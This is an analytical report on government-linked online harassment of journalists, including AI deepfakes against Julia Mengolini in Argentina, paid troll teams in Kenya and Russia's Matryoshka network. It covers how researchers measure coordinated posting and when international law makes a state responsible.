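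None of this proves that anyone got a job as a reward for harassing a journalist, but the hope of getting one may be enough to motivate people, as it was for the youth group in Azerbaijan.

For the official, one benefit is that other reporters become more careful. Mengolini told CPJ that many Argentine journalists now adjust what they say so as not to upset the government. Gillett and colleagues cite a report by the collective Periodistas Argentinas in which 80 per cent of the women journalists surveyed felt inhibited from speaking on social media by fear of attacks, and a third had changed jobs because of the violence. (The collective campaigns on this issue, and those who answered may have been worse affected than most.)

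Officials can also benefit politically. In an editorial on the abuse of Mengolini, the regional newspaper La Voz de San Justo wrote that Milei believes such conduct strengthens his electoral base. If he does, he has a reason to repost attacks even when they silence nobody, because his voters enjoy them.

Delegation also carries risks. An official who does not give the orders cannot easily stop people from going too far, and a supporter who turns from mockery to death threats may get the police involved. The public may also associate the official with material he has never seen.

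### Why creators make the AI obvious

Daepp and colleagues found that Indian creators of political fakes often avoided realism and made it plain that they had used AI.

The researchers held 55 interviews with 72 people, of whom 35 were interviewed in Taiwan around the January 2024 election and 37 in India just after that year's general election. In Taiwan they interviewed only "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers, so their evidence on creators' motives comes only from India.

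AI portrayals of politicians differ in whether they flatter or attack the person, and in whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | "Soft fake": a candidate's cloned voice sings a song | "Auth fake": a candidate approves a dubbed version of a speech |
| Attacking | "Deep roast": opposition leaders' faces appear in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": a speech contains words the candidate never said |

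They define "deepfake" more narrowly than usual, and the usual definition would cover most of the table. Fact-checkers in both places had expected many hidden attacks on candidates but saw relatively few.

The creators said that hiding their use of AI added risk and gained them little. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real, though it still conveyed the message.

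The legal risk was defamation, which usually depends on a false claim of fact. A cartoonish style or a watermark makes it easier to argue that no such claim was made. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the founder of an AI start-up, stopped making deepfakes for a time after one showing the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a scandal and the prime minister called for a ban. He later put a visible watermark on his work.

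Creators also had reputations to protect. Balram Vishwakarma, who turned a successful Instagram page into a marketing career, said the industry was small and that nobody would hire him again if they caught him doing something shady.

The creators who gave those reasons had an interest in appearing careful. Some spoke under their own names, and a consultant who had secretly faked an opponent's speech would be unlikely to tell researchers. The finding is therefore most reliable for people with a business and a public name. Daepp and colleagues point out that anonymous troll groups have much less to fear because they can abandon an account and open another. The researchers also treat sexual deepfakes as an exception. People who make them don't need a good reputation, and the law is often unclear or unenforced.

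Daepp and colleagues were studying portrayals of candidates, but their reasoning also suggests that an obvious fake is useful against a reporter because it protects the people who share it. Officials who share a convincing forgery can be accused of deceiving the public, but they can call an absurd picture a joke, even though it may humiliate the reporter about as much.

### The campaign against Julia Mengolini

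Mengolini founded the radio station Futurock. In May 2023, while Milei was running for president, she said on a comedy programme that he was in love with his sister and lived with eight dogs. He won the election that year, appointed his sister Karina secretary general of the presidency, and later sued Mengolini for slander over the remark.

Milei's hostility to the press was well known before the campaign began. In May 2025, he posted that Argentines "do not hate journalists enough" while defending an adviser who had intimidated a photographer (MercoPress, *Milei insists Argentines "do not hate journalists enough"*, 2025). According to Amnistía Internacional (2026), an official narrative casts critical journalists as "enemies" in a "cultural battle", and official accounts help spread it.

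According to Noticias del 6, FOPEA analysed about 113,000 posts from Milei's X account between December 2023 and September 2025 and found 16,806 insults. The outlet reports that 15 per cent of his posts contained harassment, which is almost exactly the number of insults divided by the number of posts. If it was calculated that way, the true share is lower, because some posts must contain more than one insult. Noticias del 6 also lists 13 of the journalists he named most often. Eleven are men, and Mengolini is not on the list.

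The attack on her began on 19 June 2025. Pro-Milei accounts claimed that she was in an incestuous relationship with her brother, turning her joke about Milei and his sister back on her. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, trolls target Argentine journalist with smear campaign* reports that posts Milei shared presented the attack as retaliation for that joke. Supporters who remembered the joke would not have needed instructions on whom to attack or what to accuse her of.

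Mengolini described the first fake video in an essay, which opposition deputies quoted when they asked Argentina's lower house to condemn the attacks (Macha, Pokoik and colleagues, 2025, *Proyecto de Resolución*). Someone had used AI to make an ordinary photograph of her and her brother, taken from her Instagram account, show them kissing on the mouth. More bizarre scenes followed. She said in an interview for CPJ's *Argentinian journalist waiting to fight President Milei in court* that a separate deepfake showed them having sex, and that trolls would send the link to anyone who asked. The Buenos Aires Herald also reported AI-generated images of intercourse and a forged legal notice in which she appeared to admit to the relationship.

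Mengolini attributes the fakes to "libertarian trolls" and does not name a maker.

The forged notice was evidently meant to deceive, but the videos may not have been. Mengolini noted in her essay that her attackers called the campaign "un vuelto" (the change a shopkeeper hands back, and slang for payback), and she took this as an admission that they knew the story was false. In Daepp and colleagues' terms, the kissing video may have been closer to a "deep roast" than to a "deepfake", though it was much crueller than their examples.

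The most detailed reconstruction of who posted first is a chapter in the collection by Gillett and colleagues. EdIPo, a political research team at the magazine Crisis, wrote the chapter. The team gathered evidence for Mengolini's criminal complaint, so it was working for one side. It searched X by date, keyword and hashtag, and looked at accounts that regularly join such attacks. It picked out 20 accounts, some for their especially violent messages and others for their prominence and reach. It then saved copies of the important posts, although some survived only as screenshots, and mapped which of the 20 accounts followed one another.

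EdIPo found that relatively marginal accounts posted both the messages that set off the campaign and the most violent ones. Larger accounts, some belonging to people in public office, then spread the accusation. This matches the third and fourth steps of the usual sequence.

However, the way the team chose the accounts weakens the finding. If the team chose some accounts because they were violent and others because they were prominent, the sample will tend to show small violent accounts and large prominent ones, whatever the wider campaign looked like. The order of events is better evidence because posts are timestamped, but an earlier post may have disappeared before anyone searched for it.

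EdIPo also describes the links among the 20 accounts as unusually dense and treats this as a preliminary sign of coordination. It does not compare them with the links among 20 other active Milei supporters, who would probably follow one another too.

Mengolini told CPJ that Milei's associate Lemoine was among the first to retweet "the video" and that Santiago Oría, who directs the presidency's audiovisual production, also shared it. She had just described two videos and did not specify which she meant. She more likely meant the kissing video, since people had to ask for a link to the other. The Buenos Aires Herald also mentions Lemoine's role, but only as Mengolini's accusation, so it does not independently confirm her account.

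The Herald quotes an associate of Milei, Agustín Romo, a legislator from Buenos Aires, who wrote that journalists "can't stand even a week of their own medicine". Milei republished the post.

### What Milei shared

Reports differ on what Milei himself did, which matters because reposting an accusation is different from distributing a sexual deepfake. CNN en Español's *Insults, use of AI and smear campaigns* (2025), published on 10 July, is among the earliest.

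| Account | How many posts | What Milei shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mengolini's essay, quoted by Macha and colleagues | More than 85 posts and reposts at the time of writing | "Messages and videos" against her |
| CNN en Español | Dozens of likes and reposts | Posts mocking her, while unknown users shared the fake video |
| Buenos Aires Herald | Several | Posts accusing her of incest |
| Gillett and colleagues | More than 100 | Posts that spread the harassment |
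| Mengolini's interview with CPJ | 93 in one weekend | Material from the attack built on the video that linked her romantically to her brother |
| CPJ's photo caption | Not given | A deepfake video of her in a sexual act |

The claim that Milei shared a sexual deepfake appears only in the caption, and the interview printed with it does not support the claim. In the interview, Mengolini said that Milei had amplified the attack based on the romantic video. She described the sexual video separately, as something that trolls sent out on request. Whoever wrote the caption most likely confused the two videos.

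Later retellings can easily repeat the mistake. MercoPress' *Argentine prosecutor charges President Javier Milei over threats and defamation against journalist* (2025), for example, correctly describes Milei as charged in a case about the spread of a fake pornographic video, but this does not mean that he spread it. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Used in Presidential Harassment Campaign Against Journalist in Argentina* more accurately says he amplified the campaign, but an AI wrote the entry from news coverage, so it is not separate evidence.

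Milei reposted the incest accusation and mockery of Mengolini. Her reference to "videos" suggests he may also have reposted the kissing video. There is no good evidence that he shared the sexual deepfake. Critics who say he shared it give him a claim he can truthfully deny, and his denial could distract from the posts he did share.

The counts are easier to reconcile. Mengolini's figure of 85 was a running total, her 93 covers a single weekend, and the count of more than 100 covers the whole campaign. All three come from Mengolini or people helping her. But EdIPo took its figure from a public website that automatically records Milei's activity on X, so anyone could in principle check that figure.

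Without that site, the count would have been much harder to make. X creates a public link for each post a user writes, including quotes of other posts with a comment. A plain repost creates no new link, although followers see who shared it, and reconstructing a repost takes technical knowledge. In October 2025, more than 98 per cent of what Milei shared was plain reposts. He therefore communicates mostly in other people's words and in the form that leaves the least public trace, which is convenient for him, though it may just be a habit.

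Ninety-three posts in a weekend is less unusual for Milei than it would be for most presidents. FOPEA's total averages about 175 posts a day, which must include reposts. If he posted at that rate that weekend, roughly a quarter of his posts were about Mengolini.

### Milei's reply

Milei departed from the last step of the usual sequence by treating the campaign as deserved. CNN en Español reported that he added a comment to one repost, translated as "They can't handle the change", almost certainly a literal rendering of slang for payback. The Herald quotes another post, written in capitals, as "We don't hate trash journalists enough", and adds that he considered 90 per cent of them corrupt.

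He gave a fuller reply in remarks about Mengolini that deputies quoted in a second draft resolution, published by the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2025). He argued that journalists had thrown the first stone, and many more, and then could not take the payback. "La gente se cansó" (people got tired of it), he added. Gillett and colleagues record a similar defence, in which he complained that journalists were always attacking his party's activists and called Mengolini a "zurda de mierda" (roughly, a "shitty lefty").

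Milei's complaint about her remark has some basis. She had joked on television about incest in his family, and La Voz de San Justo, which condemned the abuse, also criticised how she talks about people. But her remark was one sentence about a presidential candidate, and the response included threats to kill her and forged images of her brother, a private citizen.

"People got tired of it" is also a partial denial, because it implies that the public started the campaign and Milei merely agrees with it. If that is accurate, he endorsed an attack that others began. Evidence that he had singled her out shortly before 19 June would strengthen the case for incitement.

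Mengolini told CPJ that her team had traced the network and concluded that Milei headed it, and that they "understand" it to be funded by public money. Her lawyer, the politician Juan Grabois, called it a "para-state psychological terrorism network", MercoPress reported. EdIPo cites press investigations alleging that the state intelligence agency paid for such campaigns, under the political direction of the presidential adviser Santiago Caputo. It also says "Juan Doe" played a central role in coordinating what it calls "digital militias". If Juan Doe used his government post to tell accounts to attack Mengolini, an official directed the campaign. But EdIPo acknowledges that state participation and funding are difficult to prove.

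CPJ sent messages to Milei's press officers for its wider article on press freedom in Argentina and received no immediate response.

### The criminal complaint

Mengolini filed a criminal complaint in mid-July 2025 against Milei and more than 20 other people, including officials, activists and influencers. She alleged threats, public intimidation, incitement to hatred, misuse of public funds and an unlawful association, meaning a group organised to commit crimes. The court decided she was in real danger and gave her a police guard and a panic button.

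In August, Fernando Domínguez, a prosecutor in San Isidro, near Buenos Aires, formally charged Milei, Lemoine and others, according to MercoPress. PEN International's *Julia MENGOLINI* attributes the charge to a judge. MercoPress is probably right, because it names the prosecutor and Mengolini later told CPJ that no judge had yet taken up the case. A charge at this stage in Argentina means the person is under suspicion, not that they have been found guilty. Mengolini said that it was very difficult for a judge to investigate a president and that she expected a long fight.

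The first reported indictments from the journalist Julia Mengolini's complaint came in September 2026. The federal judge Sebastián Casanello indicted three Milei supporters, none known to hold office, for threatening her. He also froze assets belonging to them and barred them from leaving the country, according to El Ciudadano's *Procesaron a tres militantes libertarios por amenazas contra la periodista Julia Mengolini* (2026). One is a caretaker in an apartment building and the other two are 26-year-old men. The messages included "I'm going to kidnap you" and "you're going to end up with a bullet". El Ancasti's *Procesaron a tres militantes libertarios por las amenazas contra Julia Mengolini* also reported the decision. The three have not been convicted; an indictment of this kind means the judge thinks there is enough evidence to move towards a trial.

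Casanello wrote that the threats were serious enough to intimidate Mengolini and affect her work. He also described the possible active participation of state officials as a matter of "special institutional gravity". A prosecution unit that specialises in violence against women had raised this, as had Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders and the Argentine human-rights group CELS in submissions to the court. They argued that stigmatising language from officials encourages thousands of anonymous accounts to multiply the abuse.

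The judge's remark somewhat supports the argument, but it is not a finding that any official took part. The indictment concerns threats that the three allegedly wrote themselves and does not establish who made the fakes.

EdIPo had identified two tasks for the case after the charges: finding the people behind the threats, and showing that politicians had started, carried out and coordinated the campaign. The indictments are progress on the first task. The platforms' records can help identify who owns an anonymous account, but they may not show whether the owner was acting for someone else.

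## What evidence can link a campaign to a government?

Attribution means showing, to a stated standard of proof, who made, spread, paid for or ordered a campaign. In the Mengolini case, as in many others, attribution has stalled before anyone could show whether an official was involved.

Reporters Without Borders documented online harassment of journalists in 32 countries. Its 2018 summary, republished by Sri Lanka Brief, concedes that it is "hard to establish a direct link" between governments and these attacks. It also describes hate campaigns "orchestrated" by regimes in China, India, Turkey, Vietnam, Iran and Algeria, and calls the people who abused Rana Ayyub "Prime Minister Narendra Modi's trolls". Both could be right, because a government can run a campaign without leaving public traces. But "orchestrated" means that the government directed the campaign, and the strength of that claim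 depends on the evidence in each country.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Evidence of a government's involvement is strong if it would rarely turn up without that involvement. The table starts with the weakest kind.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can obtain it | How it could arise without the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared aims | The accounts attack people the government dislikes | Anyone who reads the posts | Sincere supporters dislike the same people |
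| Coordinated posting | The accounts act together or react to the same cues | Researchers, if they can collect posts in bulk | Fans follow the same leaders and copy one another |
| Technical traces, such as IP addresses, devices and phone numbers | One person or office runs several accounts | The platform, and police or courts that can compel it to share them | A volunteer or a private company runs the accounts |
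| An insider's account | Who gave instructions, and what they wanted | Reporters, human-rights researchers and prosecutors | The insider is mistaken, boasting or lying |
| Payment records | Money passed from one party to another | Banks, auditors and prosecutors, or reporters who obtain a leak | The money was for other work |
| An authenticated order | An official told people to attack someone | The sender and recipients, courts that seize their phones, or reporters who obtain a leak | Hardly ever, if the order is genuine |

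An order to attack a reporter is better evidence than a payment, because an influencer paid by a ministry to promote vaccination might attack the reporter on his own initiative. A payment record is usually better evidence than an insider's word, because banks create such records routinely and have no stake in the later dispute. But this ranking is only a guide, since logins from inside a ministry would be more convincing than a vague story from someone who claims to have worked there.

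A reporter can collect the two weakest kinds of evidence herself. For the rest, she needs help from others who may have reasons to refuse it, including the government she suspects. Platforms sometimes announce that they have traced a network to a government, but outsiders generally cannot check the logs behind the claim. AI developers also keep logs, which may show who made a fake.

Evidence that accounts are fake doesn't show who bought them. Reporters Without Borders named Devumi, a company that sold fake social media accounts. A journalist's private enemy could have bought those accounts as easily as a government official.

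### How researchers measure coordinated posting

Coordinated posting means that several accounts publish the same material in a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. To look for it, a researcher collects posts about the target, then chooses what to compare, such as links, images or sentences, and a time window, perhaps one minute. A program then counts how often each pair of accounts shared the same item within that window.

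Very active accounts will sometimes post the same items by chance, so the researcher converts the number of matches into a similarity score that adjusts for how much each account posts. One simple score divides the number of matching items by the number of different items the two accounts posted in total. If account A posted 40 items and account B posted 50, and 30 of these match, together they posted 60 different items (40 + 50 − 30), so their score is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.

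The researcher then sets a threshold, such as 0.4, and links every pair of accounts that scores above it. A tight cluster in the resulting network is a possible campaign. With 1,000 accounts there are 499,500 pairs to compare, so some pairs will be linked by chance even if such coincidences are rare.

The choice of threshold affects which accounts appear to belong to a campaign. Suppose account C belongs to a devoted fan who shared 60 items, 25 of which match A's. The score for A and C is 25 ÷ 75, or 0.33. With a threshold of 0.4, the program doesn't link them, but with a threshold of 0.3 the fan becomes part of the suspected campaign. No threshold is correct for every case, so researchers should try several and read the posts of accounts whose scores fall near the threshold.

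Researchers can also give rarely shared items more weight. Two accounts that repeatedly share the same obscure posts within a minute are more suspicious than two that repost the president that quickly, since thousands of people may do the same.

Generative AI makes matching posts harder. A program that looks for identical sentences will miss a campaign whose operators ask a chatbot for fifty versions of one insult. Software can compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording, but this will also match supporters who independently make the same complaint.

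### Why loyal fans can look coordinated

A test that rules out chance as the reason accounts post similar messages at the same time does not rule out the main innocent explanation, which is that fans are reacting to the same post. Fans who have switched on notifications for the president's account all learn of a new post at the same moment. Without being told to, many repost it within a minute, reuse its hashtag and copy whichever joke about the reporter is getting the most likes.

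Some fans also coordinate openly without being paid. Pop fans agree on a time to push a hashtag, and political supporters can do the same in a group chat.

Researchers can compare a government's supporters with equally active supporters of the opposition. If the government's supporters score no higher, their scores are weak evidence that they were paid. EdIPo's analysis of the Mengolini campaign had no such comparison group. Researchers can also look for behaviour that enthusiasm doesn't easily explain, such as accounts that all switch from praising the president to advertising the same product, or that paste in their instructions along with the message.

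### How much each finding should change an estimate

An example with invented numbers shows why coordination is weak evidence of payment. Suppose there have been 1,000 campaigns against journalists, and somebody paid for 300 of them. Coordination appears in 90 per cent of paid campaigns and 60 per cent of unpaid ones. Payment records turn up in 30 per cent of paid campaigns and, because of forgeries and payments for other work, in 1 per cent of unpaid ones.

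| Evidence | Paid campaigns with it (of 300) | Unpaid campaigns with it (of 700) | Chance of payment if investigators find it | Chance of payment if they look and don't find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated posting | 270 | 420 | 270 ÷ 690 = 39% | 30 ÷ 310 = 10% |
| Payment records | 90 | 7 | 90 ÷ 97 = 93% | 210 ÷ 903 = 23% |

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears in paid campaigns than in unpaid ones. Nine out of ten paid campaigns show coordination, but it is only 1.5 times as common in them as in unpaid campaigns, so finding it raises the chance that a campaign was paid for from 30 to 39 per cent. Investigators find payment records in fewer than a third of paid campaigns, but 30 times as often as in unpaid ones, so finding them raises the chance from 30 to 93 per cent.

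The last column matters when officials deny involvement. If an official points out that nobody has found a payment, the estimate falls only from 30 to 23 per cent, because most paid campaigns in the example leave no record that investigators can find. An absence of coordination would lower the estimate more.

The result also depends on the share of campaigns assumed to be paid. If that share were only 5 per cent, finding coordination would raise the probability that a campaign was paid to about 7 per cent, and finding payment records would raise it to 61 per cent. If false or misleading payment records turned up in 10 per cent of unpaid campaigns instead of 1 per cent, finding a payment record would raise the probability from the original 30 per cent to only 56 per cent.

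Nobody knows the real rates, because researchers seldom learn for certain which campaigns were paid. Even when a payment is genuine, the payer could have been a ministry, a party or a businessman hoping to please them.

### Kenya: a man who said he was paid

Amnesty International's *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (November 2025) combines an insider's account with evidence of coordination. It examines how President William Ruto's government responded online to the youth-led protests that began in June 2024 over a tax bill. Researchers held interviews and focus groups with 31 activists aged 18 to 28 and seven older ones, mostly in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kisumu. They also searched X for hashtags and phrases used in smear campaigns and mapped the accounts that took part.

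Amnesty judged coordination by signs such as the volume of posts, repeated text and AI-generated images, and accounts that amplified one another, rather than by a similarity score. In one campaign, accounts posted the same or very similar messages dozens of times within minutes. Some of their profiles invited customers to message them about paid promotion. This is better evidence of payment than the timing of the posts, but it doesn't identify a client.

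The insider, a young man whom Amnesty calls John, said he belonged to a team of about 20 people, organised through WhatsApp, who were paid to get pro-government messages into X's top five trends in Kenya. A government contact supplied the main messages, and the team turned them into posts and hashtags, often with AI-generated pictures. They started by 6 a.m. and could publish 3,000 posts in a morning. Each member ran a dozen or more accounts and kept spares in case X suspended any. When protesters made #RutoMustGo trend, the team answered with #RutoMustGoOn. John knew of five such teams.

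John's description of the method is credible because its figures are close to those of a documented campaign. Twenty people with a dozen accounts each would have 240 accounts, and 3,000 posts would be about 12 per account. The Kenyan data journalist Linda Ngari had separately analysed a campaign that used AI-generated pictures of same-sex couples to discredit the protests. She found about 200 accounts posting more than 3,000 times in one morning, or roughly 15 posts each. John said he took no part in that campaign. The simpler explanation for the match is that he knows how such campaigns are run, though he could have read Ngari's analysis, which came out eight months before Amnesty interviewed him.

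The match does not help to identify the client. Only John's account does, and Amnesty publishes no payment record, message or name to support it, perhaps because such details could expose him. John also works for commercial clients, and his claim to be among the people behind most of what trends in Kenya sounds a little like a sales pitch. If he is right about his contact, the government directed those hashtag campaigns, in Nyst and Monaco's terms.

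Amnesty also infers a "government client" from accounts that promoted both pro-government and anti-protest hashtags. This adds little evidence, because sincere supporters of Ruto would probably promote both.

John put the cost at 25,000 to 50,000 shillings ($190 to $390) a day, or about $10 to $20 per person if the team split it equally. A small business could afford that, so the scale of a campaign is not evidence that a state paid for it.

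A second possible insider is Mary Wachuka Maina, a software developer who is suing four men who worked closely with or for Ruto. She alleges that they hired her in late 2023 to build a system that would monitor critics and journalists and "operate a troll farm". She also says they showed her evidence of an existing network of pro-government accounts. The men deny her claims. She has a financial interest because she is seeking compensation, but unlike John, she has given her name, and the defendants can challenge her account in court.

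### What the Kenyan evidence does not cover

Some young women told Amnesty that attackers had used photo editing or generative AI to put their faces on pornographic images, and others said they had seen this happen. Mary, a 22-year-old activist, blamed "the bloggers", meaning people she believed the government paid, and said a picture might appear the day after a woman posted something critical. Women in a focus group in Kisumu worried that someone might photograph them in swimwear.

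Amnesty does not trace any of these images to John's team or another paid account, or say how many there were. John describes hashtags and the pictures posted with them, but not the threats that nine of the 31 young activists said they had received in private messages. A man whose profile listed him as a police officer threatened one woman, but the profile could have been false.

The BBC headline *Kenyan authorities paid trolls to threaten Gen Z protesters, Amnesty says* combines three claims: that trolls were paid, that the authorities paid them, and that the payment was for threats. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, told the BBC that the research "proves" state-sponsored trolls were driving the campaigns. The evidence makes it likely that somebody paid for some of the hashtag campaigns, and gives reason to suspect that an official did. The evidence that anyone paid for the threats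 and the sexual images is much weaker.

The interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, replied that the government "does not sanction harassment, or violence against any citizen". He added that any officer involved in unlawful conduct was individually responsible. This general denial does not address whether an official supplied messages to paid bloggers. The National Intelligence Service told Amnesty that it was aware of the allegations and would advise the relevant authorities on its findings.

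A prosecutor could test John's story by examining his phone and payment records. But the activists Amnesty interviewed did not see reporting online harassment to the police as a viable option, and officers have used Kenya's cybercrime law to arrest bloggers.

Amnesty does not count how many targets were journalists. It describes its interviewees as human-rights defenders and says that one, a student in Mombasa, is also a photojournalist. Its researchers spoke separately to journalists who had documented state violence. The study therefore helps explain how paid campaigns work in Kenya, but not how often they target reporters.

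Two campaigns in Kenya targeted news organisations. In April 2025 the BBC released *Blood Parliament*, a documentary about the shooting of protesters, and the hashtag #BBCforChaos drew 16,639 mentions and 4.9 million views on X, by the African Digital Democracy Observatory's count. Related posts attacked the activist Hanifa Adan, who had appeared in the film, with pictures of a snake in a headscarf. The second campaign followed an October 2024 investigation by the Nation newspaper into police access to phone records. Accounts spread a forged letter in which Kenya's media council appeared to announce an inquiry into the paper's owner. At least two of the accounts driving that campaign also promoted undeclared pro-government material, but accounts for hire can have many clients, so this doesn't prove that the government was behind the campaign.

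### Tek Fog: an insider story that collapsed

John's story is at least consistent with what other people observed. In January 2022, the Indian news site The Wire published a far more dramatic insider story, reporting that operatives linked to the BJP had a secret app called Tek Fog. The app could reportedly push hashtags into Twitter's trends, take over inactive WhatsApp accounts and automatically send abuse to chosen targets, including women journalists.

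The story began with an anonymous Twitter user who claimed to be a disgruntled worker in the BJP's information technology cell. The user supplied screenshots and screen recordings, but The Wire's reporters never got direct access to the app. They checked what they could without it, for example by comparing the source's claims with activity on Twitter. Companies named in the reports denied involvement. The Editors Guild of India asked the Supreme Court for an inquiry.

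In October 2022, The Wire published a different series alleging that Meta had given the head of the BJP's information technology cell special power to have Instagram posts removed. Meta called the supporting documents fabricated. The Wire retracted the series and said a member of its team had deceived it. It also took down its Tek Fog reports for review because the same person had worked on them.

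Because the report was withdrawn, it cannot count as evidence that the BJP used such an app. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the app never existed, and it doesn't affect the separate evidence that the party's cell kept lists of journalists to attack.

Tek Fog also shows the limits of the ranking. An insider with documents should be stronger evidence than coordinated posting, but screenshots are easy to fake, and generative AI has made convincing forgeries easier to produce. Comparing a source's story with public posts is also a weak check if the source could have written the story to fit them. Better checks include opening the app, getting the original files, and having someone outside the investigation examine them. A government could even plant a false document so that exposing it discredits the real ones.

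### Brandy Zadrozny and the Matryoshka network

Brandy Zadrozny, a reporter at the American news channel MS NOW, exposed a set of fake videos on X in September 2026. In them, celebrities such as Julia Roberts appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats in the midterm elections. *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* (Shalev, 2026) reports that fake clips then circulated in which Zadrozny appeared to retract her reporting. It attributes both sets of fakes to Matryoshka, a network linked to Russia.

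Her case differs from Mengolini's because the suspected government is foreign and the clips were false statements, not sexual humiliation.

Connecting such a clip to the Russian state takes three steps, and the evidence is weaker at each one. Investigators have to show that particular accounts posted the clip, that those accounts belong to Matryoshka, and that the state runs or pays for Matryoshka.

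AntiBot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, named the Matryoshka network. According to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), the network creates fake profiles that pose as ordinary people, news outlets or think tanks, and posts identical material on several platforms at once. The project gave The Insider links to the original posts of 16 celebrity videos, which the outlet says confirm that the accounts belong to the network. This attribution relies on expert pattern-matching by the group that first defined the pattern. Shalev writes that Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, also analysed the operation. A second analysis offers some protection against one group's mistakes.

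Genuine support is a much less plausible explanation for the Russian campaigns than for those researchers have studied in Argentina or Kenya. The Insider's *The Kremlin's Matryoshka bot network brings Sweden's prime minister into its fake stories* (2026) describes seven fakes in the style of international news outlets that appeared on X within an hour in August 2026, all attacking Swedish politicians. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that videos posted by Russian bots gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Real fans do not behave this way, so somebody was evidently inflating the view counts, but it is not possible to tell who from the counts alone.

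Meduza reports that two members of Congress, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, described a classified intelligence report that blames Moscow for using AI to spread disinformation about candidates. Both sit on intelligence committees, so they were in a position to know what the report contained. But both are Democrats, the party the videos attacked, and the public cannot read the report. In Meduza's account, the lawmakers blame Russia only in general, and the name Matryoshka comes from the bot trackers.

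Neither The Insider's articles nor Meduza's mention the Zadrozny clips. The same network may well have made them, since they served the same campaign and appeared within days of it. But this attribution has less support than the one for the celebrity videos, and a sympathiser could have made a copycat clip.

There is stronger evidence of a government link for another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, which publishes fakes under the names of foreign news outlets. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, investigated it from the inside and lists Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind its European campaign. Unlike posting patterns, names and job titles can tie an operation to a state. Doppelgänger and Matryoshka both imitate the press and favour the Kremlin, but those similarities are not enough to apply Lyndell's evidence to Matryoshka.

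Official accusations need the same scrutiny. InternetUA's *Росія використовує ШІ-копії відомих журналісток для поширення дезінформації* (November 2026) reported that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation blamed Russia for AI copies of well-known women journalists. The center said TikTok had removed more than 90 fake videos and 20 accounts in October alone. The center may have intelligence it cannot publish, but it belongs to a country at war with Russia. Some of the fakes were also used in fraud schemes, which criminals can run without a state's help. TikTok's removals support the claim that the videos were fake, but don't show who made them.

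People who spread a foreign government's fakes may have no tie to that government. Lautman (2026) writes in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that American accounts with large followings shared the network's fakes about a German election, often without realising where they came from. If an American politician reposted a fake clip of Zadrozny retracting her story, the politician would be amplifying it, perhaps out of carelessness or malice towards her, but the repost would not be evidence of contact with Moscow.

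## When is a state legally responsible for accounts it does not control?

Under international law, a state can be responsible for harassment by accounts it does not run. The harassment can count as the state's own conduct if officials carried it out, ordered it or later took it over. The state can also be responsible if it failed in its duty to protect the journalist, by adding to a known danger or by not investigating. A failure to protect is usually easier to prove, because the journalist doesn't have to show who was behind the campaign.

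In both cases the state is responsible, and it often has to pay compensation. Punishing the people who made the fakes is a matter for national criminal law.

### When harassment counts as the state's own conduct

The main rules are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as binding customary law. They determine when conduct counts as a state's own. That conduct is unlawful only if it also breaks one of the state's international obligations, such as the duty to respect privacy or freedom of expression.

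Article 4 covers state organs, which include ministries, police forces, courts, parliaments and presidents. If a ministry's press officer posts a fake nude of a reporter on the ministry's account, the post counts as an act of the state. Under Article 7, this is true even if her superiors had forbidden it, as long as she was acting in an official capacity. A ruling party is not normally a state organ, so Article 4 does not cover a party volunteer's posts.

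Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simplest case. The Kenyan whom Amnesty International calls John said a government contact supplied his team's messages. If that is true, and the contact was acting for the government, the team's hashtags were probably the state's conduct, but a sexual fake that one member made on his own initiative probably was not, because the instructions didn't cover it.

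Without instructions, the journalist has to show control, and international courts have disagreed about how much control is enough.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, set the stricter test, "effective control", in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel group in Nicaragua, and had helped to choose targets. The ICJ held that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have had to control the particular operations in which the contras committed the abuses.

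In 1999, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić. Under this test, a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps to plan its general activities, even if it does not direct each operation. For individuals and unorganised groups, the tribunal still looked for specific instructions or later public approval. The ICJ rejected the looser test for state responsibility in 2007, so a journalist would probably have to meet the stricter one.

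Suppose a ministry pays a marketing firm that runs fifty accounts, and approves the firm's general plan each month. In March the accounts publish a deepfake of a reporter, which was not in the plan. The payments and planning might amount to overall control, if a court applied to a marketing firm a test designed for armed groups. To show effective control, the reporter would need evidence that the ministry controlled the March attack on her. Neither test would cover a loose crowd of the president's fans.

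### Why a repost may not be enough

Article 11 makes a state responsible for other people's conduct if it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own. According to the Commission's commentary, verbal approval is generally not enough.

The standard example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, reportedly telephoned the militants that evening to congratulate them. The ICJ held that his congratulations did not change the attack's "initially independent and unofficial character". Later, Khomeini decreed that the militants would keep the embassy and the hostages until the United States handed over the former Shah. The ICJ treated the occupation from then on as Iran's own act, because the state had decided to continue it and was using it to press a demand.

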